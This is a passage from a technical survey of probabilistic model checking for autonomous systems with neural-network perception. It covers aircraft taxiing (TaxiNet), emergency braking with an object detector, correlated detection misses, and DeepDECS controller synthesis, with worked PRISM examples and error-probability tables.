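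The checking is this fast because the model no longer contains the network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the network and replaces only the camera, using a second network that generates what the camera would see from a given position under given conditions. A verifier then computes limits on how the controller can respond to any image the second network can generate. This gives a worst-case answer without probabilities, but takes much more computation. The taxiing benchmark in this line of research uses a far smaller network that reads grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. On a braking benchmark with images of 32 by 32 pixels, verification took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The guarantee also covers only the generated images, and Akinwande and colleagues note that these have no formal link to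 the output of a real camera. Both approaches therefore depend on how well some set of images represents the world.

### Rejecting doubtful images

Rejecting images that the network will probably misread can make the system safer without retraining. Păsăreanu and colleagues do this with a run-time guard, a set of rules about the values of individual neurons. If an image meets all eight conditions of one rule, the network's estimate is likely to be off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The check takes little extra computation because the network computes these values anyway.

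If an image fails the check, the system takes another one. After a set number of failures in a row, M, it stops and hands over to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot. In the model this takes one more command, again with the variables renamed:

```
[] stage=0 & fails<M -> 0.821:(pass'=1)&(stage'=1)&(fails'=0)
                      + 0.179:(pass'=0)&(fails'=fails+1);
```

The variable `pass` records whether the image passed, `fails` counts failures in a row, and `stage` keeps the parts of the loop in order. The probability of 0.821 again comes from counting images, of which 9,125 out of 11,108 passed. On the images that passed, the network picks the right position class 65.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% on all images, and the right heading class 76% of the time, compared with 70.0%. The network therefore got the heading right in only about 42% of the rejected images. The guard does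 pick out images the network misreads, but it also rejects many that the network reads correctly.

With new confusion matrices built from the accepted images alone, PRISM computed lower probabilities for both kinds of failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues also report that the system very rarely hands over. In the model, the chance of M failures in a row is 0.179 to the power of M, which is 0.0057 for three failures and 0.0002 for five. This assumes that each image is independent of the last, but conditions such as glare usually persist, so the system would probably hand over more often than the model predicts.

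### What the counts leave out

The probabilities in the table are point estimates. The estimate of 0.107, for example, comes from 211 misreadings out of 1,972 and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.093 to 0.121. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker FACT to work out how this uncertainty affects the whole system. FACT takes a Markov chain with symbols in place of the measured probabilities, along with the observed counts for each symbol, and computes a confidence interval for the probability that the system meets or violates a requirement.

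The intervals were narrower for the system with the guard. But FACT works with algebraic expressions in all these symbols, which quickly become unwieldy, and it could not analyze more than four steps within two hours. With fixed numbers, PRISM analyzed thirty steps in a fraction of a second.

The intervals also don't account for the network reading a left heading as right. This never happened in 2,101 images, and the model treats it as impossible. FACT's input has no symbol for it either, because Păsăreanu and colleagues left out all transitions they had not observed. Yet the mistake can lead directly to a heading error, because the controller would turn an aircraft that is already heading left further to the left. If the true probability of this mistake were p, the chance of not seeing it in 2,101 independent images would be (1 − p)^2101. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0014, which is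 therefore the 95% upper bound on p.

The omission hardly matters in the two-step calculation. Even at the upper bound, the mistake would add only 0.121 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.0002 to a failure probability of 0.0098. The omission would matter a great deal for a better network. If the observed mistakes were so rare that the computed failure probability was one in a million, unobserved mistakes could easily make up most of the real risk, and ruling them out by counting would take millions of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a formal proof about the network could show that certain mistakes never happen.

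The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent, a simplification that probably matters more. The heading error at the second step requires both at once, and the figure of 0.037 comes from multiplying their probabilities. If the network misread the position every time it mistook a right heading for left, perhaps because both mistakes happen in poor light, the probability would be 0.107. With the same first step, the chance of a heading error would then be 0.028, almost three times as high. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that counting the combinations of position and heading in a single, larger matrix avoids the assumption.

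They call their abstraction conservative because it allows for every estimate the network might give. But the zeros and the assumed independence can both make the result too low, so the abstraction isn't conservative in the stricter sense of never underestimating.

### The conditions behind the images

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent draws from the same distribution that the aircraft will meet in operation, and that this distribution doesn't change over time. This assumption is the largest source of uncertainty, regardless of the number of images. They call relaxing it "a challenging but important task for future research".

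There was already evidence that TaxiNet is sensitive to such changes. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran an earlier version in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the starting position. The aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway.

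The system did well in the late morning but consistently failed early in the morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway where a crossing runway interrupted the markings. On clear afternoons its performance was erratic, even though the pictures were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also reran the failed tests with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every one, so the failures came from the network and not the controller.

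Retraining on more varied images greatly improved the network's performance. The best retrained version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still couldn't handle the crossing.

A confusion matrix made from pictures taken at noon would have missed nearly all of this. One made from pictures taken throughout the day would include the bad conditions but average them with the rest, so its error rates would not apply to an aircraft taxiing at dawn.

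### Bright and dark as separate scenarios

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits Boeing's images into a bright and a dark set and makes a confusion matrix for each. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark images, the network gave the correct answer 499 times and reported a left heading 621 times. In the bright images, the numbers were 964 and 44. These matrices count position and heading together, so the model no longer has to assume that the two kinds of error are independent.

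Watson and colleagues define a scenario as a fixed number of steps under one condition, here 20 steps in bright or dark light. They analyse each scenario once and store the result as a summary, which they can then combine with others. Their illustration has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and an error state that the system can't leave:

| Start | Ends in s₁ | Ends in s₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
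| s₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| s₂ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The summary consists of a matrix A, which holds the four numbers for the ordinary states, and a vector b, which holds the two error probabilities. If the scenario runs twice, starting from s₁, the system fails in the first run with probability 0.2. It starts the second run in s₁ with probability 0.6 and in s₂ with probability 0.2, so failures in the second run add 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14, for a total of 0.34. In general, a scenario with summary (A₁, b₁) followed by one with summary (A₂, b₂) has the summary (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂). For TaxiNet, with five positions and three headings, A has 15 rows and 15 columns.

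The next table gives the failure probability over two scenarios in a row, 40 steps in all. In each column, the aircraft must start in the stated situation with probability at least 0.9, and each number is for the worst start that meets this condition. "Pooled" means a single matrix made from all the images, as in the 2023 analysis.

| Lighting | Centred and straight | Within 4.8 m of the line | Far right |
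|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled throughout | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the pooled result is ten times the modelled figure for constant bright light and little more than half the modelled figure for constant darkness. It is also lower than the results for both mixed sequences. This is probably because the pooled model draws the lighting afresh at every step, so a well-lit image often arrives in time to correct a mistake, whereas real darkness continues from one step to the next.

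The order of the conditions also affects the probability of failure. An aircraft that starts within 4.8 metres of the line fails with probability 0.570 if the dark stretch comes first and 0.371 if it comes last. Presumably, starting with the bright stretch gives the controller time to bring the aircraft back to the centre before the network becomes unreliable.

Computing all the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, and combining them takes almost no time. Analysing the whole sequence directly in PRISM was quicker for two bright scenarios in a row, taking 7 seconds, but it took 482 seconds for 64 in a row. Each new sequence would also need a new PRISM analysis.

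### When nobody knows the order

An operator usually can't predict when the light will change, so Watson and colleagues use a proof rule that covers any number of scenarios in any order. The rule requires a condition on the probabilities of the states that still holds after each scenario, provided the system hasn't failed.

In the two-state example, one such condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst starting distribution it allows has 0.7 on s₁ and 0.3 on s₂, which gives a failure probability of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.17. (Watson and colleagues print 0.15, which is slightly too low.) If the system survives the scenario, its new probabilities again satisfy the condition, so the next run also fails with probability at most 0.17. The probability of a failure within k runs is therefore at most 1 − 0.83^k. For two runs, this bound is 0.311, while the exact worst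 case is 0.301.

With several scenarios, the condition must still hold after each one, and a single limit on the failure probability must apply to them all. The order of the scenarios then doesn't matter. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark stretches, Watson and colleagues prove that the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − 0.694^k, which is 0.306 for one stretch, 0.52 for two and 0.84 for five. The bound is this high because it has to cover the case where every stretch is dark. For bright stretches alone they prove a bound of 1 − 0.99^k, which is still below 0.1 after ten stretches, or 200 steps. Both bounds apply only if the aircraft starts in a state, or a mixture of states, that satisfies the condition.

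The same method works for conditions other than light. Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated model racing car whose network reads laser distance measurements, with left turns, right turns and straights as the scenarios. A car that starts well placed fails with probability 0.069 on a loop of four right turns and 0.338 on a loop of four left turns, so a designer would know to work on left turns. They also proved that the failure probability on straights is exactly 0 for any length of track. That result has the same weakness as the zero in TaxiNet's heading matrix, because the model treats every misreading that didn't occur in the test data as impossible.

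The scenarios are simplified. Somebody has to list the conditions beforehand and collect images for each, and the light has to switch from bright to dark with no dusk in between. The probabilities are again point estimates. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed failure probabilities "with a grain of salt".

### Checking the model somewhere new

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to test whether an existing model still applies in a new environment, such as an airport that matches none of the listed conditions. They build an interval MDP, with a confidence interval for each probability of a misreading, and a model checker computes the highest failure probability the intervals allow. Then they collect labelled images in the new environment and estimate how likely the misreading probabilities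 there are to lie within the original intervals.

For example, TaxiNet's matrix shows that the network read a left heading as straight in 91 of 2,101 images, which gives an interval of roughly 0.035 to 0.053 for the probability of this mistake. If the network makes the mistake in 400 of 2,000 images at another airport, the true probability there is almost certainly close to 0.2, far outside the interval, and the old safety result no longer applies. If it makes the mistake in only 86 of the 2,000, the true probability very likely lies inside the interval, and the result can be kept with a stated degree of confidence. With only 20 images, there would be too little data to tell with much confidence whether the result still applies.

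For each state, the calculation starts with a prior in which all possible sets of probabilities are equally likely, uses Bayes' rule to update it with the new counts, and computes how much of the updated distribution falls within the intervals. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial route-following task and on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. It reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones.

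This produces one confidence value per state, with no obvious way to combine them. The lowest value is the cautious choice, but a single state with very few images can make it too low to be useful. Peper and colleagues therefore recommend the median. The median can be high even if the model is wrong in almost half of the states. On a taxiway, those could include the states near the edge, which appear in few images because a well-controlled aircraft seldom goes there.

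## An object detector that triggers emergency braking

Most of the TaxiNet analyses took their error probabilities from counts of test images and treated them as exact, so a computed failure probability could easily be too low. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability with a range wide enough to keep the chance of such an underestimate within a limit the engineer chooses, say 5%. The result is an interval MDP, from which a model checker computes the lowest and highest crash probabilities that the ranges allow.

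The example is automatic emergency braking. As a car drives towards a stationary car, an object detector, which is a neural network, checks each camera image for an obstacle. When it reports one, a controller brakes. A single miss does little harm, because the next image arrives a fraction of a second later, but a long series of misses leaves the car too little distance to stop. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 50 metres away at the start, the detector has 1.25 seconds to find it.

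The detector finds near obstacles more reliably than distant ones. Its detection rate varies continuously with distance, but a finite model can include only finitely many rates.

### From test drives to ranges

A preprint of the same work, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), describes the method in detail. The engineer drives the car towards the obstacle many times and records, for each image, the distance and whether the detector found the obstacle. The engineer then groups the images into distance bins, for instance 5 metres wide. If bin i contains nᵢ images and the detector found the obstacle in cᵢ of them, the point estimate of the bin's detection rate is cᵢ/nᵢ.

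The next step puts a Clopper–Pearson interval around each estimate. This interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, contains all the detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. Let X be the number of detections in nᵢ independent images, and let αᵢ be the probability of error that the engineer accepts for this bin. The lower limit Lᵢ and the upper limit Uᵢ are the solutions of two equations:

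- Pr(X ≥ cᵢ) = αᵢ/2 when the true rate is Lᵢ
- Pr(X ≤ cᵢ) = αᵢ/2 when the true rate is Uᵢ

A rate below Lᵢ would make a count as high as the observed one too unlikely, and a rate above Uᵢ would make a count as low as the observed one too unlikely. If the detector found nothing, Lᵢ is 0, and if it found everything, Uᵢ is 1. The equations use the exact distribution of X, so the interval misses the true rate with probability at most αᵢ, however few images there are. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, is narrower but has no such guarantee. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also uses Clopper–Pearson for a perception component because of this guarantee, despite the wider ranges.

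With these intervals, a mistake that never occurred in testing, such as TaxiNet reading a left heading as right, no longer counts as impossible.

The intervals have to be correct in all bins at once. If each of ten intervals misses with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 0.5. This follows from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide the total permitted error α among the bins. With α = 0.05 and ten equal shares, each bin gets αᵢ = 0.005, which makes each interval about 43% wider than it would be at αᵢ = 0.05. Even a thousand bins would only about double the width.

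One problem remains. The interval covers the average detection rate in the bin, but a real car is always at one particular distance, where the rate may be higher or lower. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the data, an S-shaped curve with the formula

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x is the distance, x₀ is the distance at which the rate is one half, and k sets the steepness. From the slope of the fitted curve they derive δᵢ, the amount by which the rate may change within bin i. The final range is [Lᵢ − δᵢ, Uᵢ + δᵢ].

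### One bin in numbers

Cleaveland and colleagues also tried the method on an artificial detector whose true curve they knew, with k = −0.1 and x₀ = 35 metres. It detects the obstacle 50% of the time at 35 metres and 62% at 30 metres. Suppose a bin covers this stretch and contains 4,300 images, roughly the number their simulated test drives produce for every 5 metres. The average detection rate in the bin is 0.562, so the expected number of detections is about 2,416. For that count and αᵢ = 0.005, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.540 to 0.583.

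The true rates at both ends of the bin lie outside this interval, and more data would only narrow it around the average. The curve changes by 0.122 across the bin. Widening the interval by this amount on each side gives a range of 0.42 to 0.71, which covers all the true rates in the bin (0.50 to 0.62). The method adds the full change on both sides because the average could lie close to either extreme if most of the images came from one end of the bin.

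Choosing a bin width involves a trade-off. The next table repeats the calculation for bins centred on 35 metres, with 862 images per metre and a total error of 0.05 divided equally among all bins up to 50 metres.

| Bin width | Images in the bin | Clopper–Pearson interval | Change of the curve | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 86 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.0025 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 1 m | 862 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.025 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
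| 5 m | 4,310 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.124 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 10 m | 8,620 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.245 | 0.24 to 0.76 |

A bin width of about 1 metre works best here. Narrow bins give the model more states, which makes it slower to check, and very narrow ones contain too few images. In wide bins, the curve changes too much.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the bounds computed from the interval MDP contain the true probability of a crash. The 1 − α probability is over the random test drives used as data, so if many engineers each collected their own data and applied the method with α = 0.05, at most about one in twenty would get bounds that do not contain the true probability.

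The proof assumes that the true detection rate changes by no more than δᵢ within each bin. The rate doesn't have to follow a logistic curve exactly, but the fitted curve must not understate how much the rate varies. No amount of data in the bins guarantees this. Suppose the detector works badly at one distance, perhaps because a shadow then falls across the obstacle. A smooth curve would miss the dip, and if the curve is nearly flat there, δᵢ would be close to 0 and the range would be too narrow.

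The models of the controller and of the car's movement must be conservative as well. The model divides distance and speed into small ranges, so a car that is somewhere between 40 and 45 metres away may end up in any of several ranges after the next step. The model includes all of these as choices, as in an ordinary MDP, and the checker finds the worst and best cases.

These choices make the model slow to check. An earlier braking study by the same group, *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021), removed some of them by assuming that being closer or faster is always more dangerous and keeping only the most dangerous option in each state. This cut PRISM's running time by about a factor of ten. To test the assumption, the researchers built a model small enough to go through all 11,664 policies, with a car that starts 9 metres from the obstacle at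 1.2 metres per second. The full model gave a probability of at least 0.986 of avoiding a collision, while the reduced model gave 0.990, which is slightly too optimistic. Of the 17 pairs of states they compared, 15 fitted the assumption under every policy, but the other two did so under only 50% and 66% of policies. The researchers suspect that these two lie near a boundary where the controller changes its behaviour. A car that is slightly closer may brake earlier and so be safer.

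### The test in a driving simulator

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a real detector, a version of YOLO11, in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. In 500 test drives, the car approached an obstacle, a red Toyota Prius, at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away. The drives produced 181,000 images with known distances, which supplied the ranges for the model.

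They then ran 500 drives with the braking system switched on, starting at 50 metres and 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them. The estimated crash probability is therefore 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70. (In the 2021 study, which started at 160 metres with the same speed but a different setup, the car crashed in only 20 of 300 runs.)

The bounds from the full method contained this whole interval at every bin width tested. Without the widening by δᵢ, the bounds were correct only for narrow bins. Ranges based only on the statistical uncertainty of the logistic curve failed for narrow bins, although the same approach had been almost perfect for the artificial detector, whose true curve was logistic. Point estimates also produced ranges, because the model still contains the choices about distance and speed, but these ranges did not contain the true value at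 any bin width.

This success means more if the bounds were narrow, since a range from 0 to 1 would also have contained the true value every time. Cleaveland and colleagues show the widths only in a chart, without giving numbers. For the artificial detector, they call their bounds "quite conservative" at larger bin widths and leave tightening them to future work. They also found that adding only 70% of δᵢ was still enough in that experiment, so this detector did not need the full widening.

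Wide bounds are hard to avoid because the uncertainty about each image compounds over a series of images. In the bin from 30 to 35 metres, the final range for the detection rate was 0.42 to 0.71, so the detector misses between 29% and 58% of images. At these rates, the probability of ten misses in a row is between 0.000004 and 0.004, so a twofold range for one image becomes a thousandfold range for ten.

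The test also covers only one starting distance, one speed and one obstacle. Every bin width used the same 181,000 images, so success at every width is much weaker evidence than success on the same number of separate data sets.

### Images that resemble one another

Each of the 500 test drives produced 362 images on average. At 6 metres per second, the approach takes about 35 seconds, so the drives produced roughly ten images a second, each taken 0.6 metres closer than the last. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so misses tend to occur several in a row. The Clopper–Pearson intervals treat the images as independent, and so does the model, apart from the effect of distance.

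In a 5-metre bin, each drive contributes eight or nine images. In the extreme case where all the images from a drive agree, the 4,300 images carry only as much information as 500, and the interval around a rate of 0.5 would need to be about ±0.06 instead of ±0.02. This error is substantial, but smaller than the 0.124 that the method adds on each side for the change within the bin.

The effect on the model can be far larger. Suppose the detector misses half of all images. If the misses are independent, ten in a row have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Now suppose that misses persist, so that each miss leads to another with probability a, and each detection leads to another detection with the same probability. In PRISM, with a = 0.9, this takes two commands:

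```
[] seen=1 -> 0.9:(seen'=1) + 0.1:(seen'=0);
[] seen=0 -> 0.1:(seen'=1) + 0.9:(seen'=0);
```

The detector still misses half of all images in the long run, so a count of detections would give the same rate as before. But the chance that ten given images are all misses is now 0.5 × a⁹:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a series of misses | Probability of ten misses in a row |
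|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 2 images | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 images | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 images | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 100 images | 0.46 |
| 1 | endless | 0.5 |

The ranges in an interval MDP offer some protection against correlated misses. The checker may pick a different value from the range at every step, so the bounds remain valid as long as the detection rate stays within the range, whatever happened before. With a range of 0.42 to 0.71, the bounds allow for persistence in which a miss follows a miss with probability up to 0.58. A detector with a = 0.9 would be far outside this limit. The extra width that Cleaveland and colleagues add for changes within a bin may therefore also have accounted for some correlation in CARLA, although their theorem doesn't guarantee this.

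In CARLA, the point estimates failed however narrow the bins were, possibly because of such correlation. With the artificial detector, whose results are independent coin flips at each distance, they behaved much like the method without widening, which was correct for very narrow bins. The point estimates may also have failed in CARLA because the test images come from a car moving steadily at 6 metres per second, while the braking runs started at 20.

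### Evidence that persistence matters

Several simulation studies have found that the length of the gaps in detection matters more than the overall detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a detector by how often it detects an object and how long it goes without detecting it. When a simulated car followed another vehicle, more frequent detection reduced collisions, but the length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserted false perceptions into a simulated automated car and also found a direct link between how long they persisted and the harm they caused. Their probability had a less simple relationship with the risk of an accident.

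The usual scores for object detectors don't capture this. *PEM* (2023), a paper on modelling perception errors for virtual tests, gives the example of two vehicles in different lanes. The detector flickers between seeing and missing the first, and loses the second for longer stretches. The longer gaps may be more dangerous, even though the flickering looks worse. Average precision, a standard score, is computed over separate images, so it doesn't reflect the order in which the misses occur.

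Many driving systems also contain a tracker, a program that keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it. This protects much better against isolated misses than against persistent ones. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses 10% of images independently, the probability that it misses all of a given 14 consecutive images is 10⁻¹⁴. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, that probability rises to 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 0.025.

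*The missing link* (2021) develops a way to argue that a perception component is safe. It looks at patterns of errors over a whole drive and separates hazardous errors from harmless ones, since missing a vehicle far away may have no consequences. A single miss rate for all images gives little information about these patterns or about which errors are hazardous.

### Putting the history into the model

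A model can represent persistence if its state includes recent detection results. The 2021 braking study did this, using 180,500 images to estimate a separate detection probability for each 10-metre bin and each combination of the last three results. Three results have eight combinations, so 20 bins need 160 probabilities, with an average of about 1,100 images for each.

Even this short memory can make the model much more accurate. Suppose the detector misses 90% of images on the half of drives with poor light, and 10% on the other half. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.174. A model with a single miss rate of 0.5 gives 0.001, while a model that uses the last three results gives 0.173, because three misses in a row are strong evidence of poor light.

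However, the 2021 study used point estimates, and the ranges in the 2025 method depend only on distance. One could combine the two by computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for each distance bin and history. Under the union bound, the larger number of intervals would widen each one only slightly, but the data would be spread unevenly among them. At distances where the detector is usually right, three misses in a row are rare, so the interval for the next result would be widest after three misses, when the danger is greatest. The proof would also have to assume that three results are enough history, since otherwise the images behind each interval would still not be independent.

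The speed of the test drives can also affect how many images in a row the detector misses the obstacle. At ten images a second, a car travelling at 6 metres per second moves 0.6 metres between images, while one at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres. Misses that depend on the exact view of the obstacle will therefore last for fewer images at the higher speed, but misses caused by poor light will last for just as many. Test drives at a single speed can't distinguish these two causes.

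Counting whole drives avoids the problem of correlated images if the drives are independent. An engineer could count the drives that contain a dangerous series of misses and compute one Clopper–Pearson interval from that count. But this leaves only 500 observations instead of 181,000. If none of the 500 drives contained such a series, the upper limit of the 95% interval would still be a probability of about 0.007 per drive.

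## Designing a controller around an imperfect classifier

The taxiing and braking analyses start with a finished controller and compute how often it fails. A checker can also help an engineer choose a controller by computing how well many candidates perform. DeepDECS does this for systems that perceive through a neural-network classifier. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues introduced it in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022) and developed it further in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024).

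The running example is a robot that moves between waypoints in a warehouse and may run into another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. Collisions cause damage and delay but aren't catastrophic, so the robot can accept some risk of collision to move faster.

### Checking each reading

DeepDECS first runs one or more checks on every reading the network produces. Calinescu and colleagues use two:

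- The confidence check passes if the network's score for its answer is at least 0.8, after an adjustment that brings the scores closer to the true frequencies.
- The robustness check passes if no change to the input smaller than a set distance (0.05) would change the answer.

A reading can pass both and still be wrong. DeepDECS therefore counts how often the network errs when the checks pass and how often when they fail, with a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results. One check gives two matrices and n checks give 2ⁿ. These are the counts for the robot with the confidence check alone:

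| True situation | Check | Read as "collision" | Read as "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| No collision course | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| No collision course | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

When the robot is not on a collision course, the network is right in 95% of the cases that pass but only 50% of those that fail.

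The counts become transition probabilities as they did for TaxiNet, except that the total for each true situation covers both matrices. A robot on a collision course, for example, gets a "clear" reading that passes the check with probability 180/5,621 = 0.032. (The worked example in the 2024 paper divides by the total of each matrix instead. This contradicts the paper's own formula, and the probabilities for each situation would add up to 2.)

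### Leaving the choices open

The engineer supplies a Markov chain of the rest of the system, written as if perception were perfect. A program then adds the network's reading and the check result to the state. The controller's decisions stay open as unknown numbers, here the four probabilities of waiting `a` to `d`:

```
[decide] turn=3 & seen=1 & pass  -> a:(wait'=true) + (1-a):(wait'=false);
[decide] turn=3 & seen=1 & !pass -> b:(wait'=true) + (1-b):(wait'=false);
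[decide] turn=3 & seen=2 & pass  -> c:(wait'=true) + (1-c):(wait'=false);
[decide] turn=3 & seen=2 & !pass -> d:(wait'=true) + (1-d):(wait'=false);
```

The variable `seen` is 1 for a "collision" reading and 2 for "clear". The model also includes the true situation, because the checker needs it to recognise collisions, but none of these commands refers to it.

This is why an ordinary MDP won't work. Its policies may depend on the whole state, so the checker would find a policy that waits exactly when the robot is truly on a collision course, and no real controller could follow it. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) would hide the true situation from the policy, but Calinescu and colleagues decided against using one because the available checkers couldn't find policies for such complex combinations of requirements. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*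 (2023) uses a POMDP and works with the network itself instead of a confusion matrix, but it optimises only a single total reward.

The robot must have a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching the next waypoint without a collision. The two objectives are to maximise this probability and minimise the expected time. DeepDECS tries every combination of values for the unknowns, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and PRISM analyses each of the resulting 14,641 candidates. Among the candidates that meet the requirement, the search keeps those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate is better on one objective without being worse on the other.

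### One waypoint in numbers

In the robot's model, another agent is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. Travelling to the next waypoint takes 9.95 time units, a collision adds 2.57, and each wait adds 5. After waiting, the robot looks again, and the model draws a new situation.

Suppose the controller goes on only if nobody is nearby or the network gives a "clear" reading that passes the check. The chance of going on into a collision is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.0064 per look. The chance of waiting is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.032 − 0.75 × 0.579) = 0.446, where 0.579 is the probability of a passing "clear" reading when there is no danger. The probability x of a collision before the next waypoint therefore satisfies x = 0.0064 + 0.446x, which gives x = 0.0116. The same calculation for other controllers gives:

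| When the controller waits | Collision probability | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.200 | 10.5 |
| "Collision" readings that pass | 0.131 | 10.8 |
| All "collision" readings | 0.028 | 12.3 |
| All readings except "clear" ones that pass | 0.012 | 14.0 |
| All "collision" readings and 83% of "clear" ones | 0.012 | 22.6 |
| Whenever anyone is nearby | 0 | 30.0 |

The first two controllers violate the requirement, and the third ignores the check. Trusting a "clear" reading only when it passes the check cuts the collision probability by more than half and makes the journey 14% longer. Without the check, the controller could reach the same low risk only by also waiting after most "clear" readings, picked at random, and the journey would take 22.6 time units instead of 14.0. That controller is not Pareto-optimal once the check is available. The choice among the remaining controllers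 depends on how serious a collision would be, so DeepDECS returns them all and lets the engineer decide.

### What the theorems cover

Calinescu and colleagues prove that whatever a controller with imperfect perception achieves, one with perfect perception could achieve too. The controller in the example waits with probability 0.968 when the robot is on a collision course and 0.421 otherwise. A robot that knew the true situation could copy this by waiting at random with the same probabilities. An engineer can therefore analyse the perfect-perception model first, and if no controller meets the requirements there, using the network better won't help. Controllers with imperfect perception can't always match those with perfect perception, however. With perfect perception, the robot could avoid every collision in an expected 11.2 time units, and none of the controllers in the table comes close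 to that.

They also prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because the new controller can ignore the result. Even a check that is usually wrong is useful once the counts show this. They compare such a check to a weather forecast that keeps predicting sunshine on rainy days, so that its regular readers learn to take an umbrella when it predicts sun.

The theorem assumes exact probabilities, but the method uses point estimates. Each additional check spreads the same test data over twice as many matrices, so some counts become small or zero. Such counts are more dangerous in design than in analysis because the search favours whichever controller looks safest in the model. If the count of 180 in the first table had been 0 by chance, the controller that relies on passing "clear" readings would appear to avoid all collisions, and the search would favour it because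 the data did not show the risk of those readings.

### The robot and the driver

The robot's network is very small, with layers of 40, 19 and 2 nodes. It takes five numbers as input, and no camera images: the other agent's relative position (two numbers), speed, heading and rate of turn. Calinescu and colleagues generated 10,000 examples with a collision and 10,000 without in a two-dimensional simulator, and set aside a fifth for testing. That would give 4,000 test cases, but the matrices above contain 49,000, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

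The second application monitors the driver of a car that mostly drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movements, heart rate, skin response and data about the car. At each check, made every 4 seconds, the controller chooses one of eight combinations of optical, acoustic and haptic alerts. In the model, each check adds 1 point of risk if the driver is semi-attentive and 4 if the driver is inattentive. Alerts add nuisance points, up to 20 per check for an attentive driver and 6 for others. Over a 45-minute trip (675 checks), the controller should minimise both expected risk and expected nuisance, and must keep them to at most 100 and 6,000 points respectively.

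With one check on the network, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 ways to assign alerts to readings, and with two there are far more. Calinescu and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best controllers found so far. PRISM evaluates each candidate the algorithm generates, so the controllers returned meet the requirements in the model, but the search may miss better ones.

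To compare the results, they computed the average distance between the best trade-offs possible with perfect perception and the nearest ones the synthesised controllers achieve. Smaller is better. The distances mix different units, so one can compare numbers only within a column:

| Checks used | Robot | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
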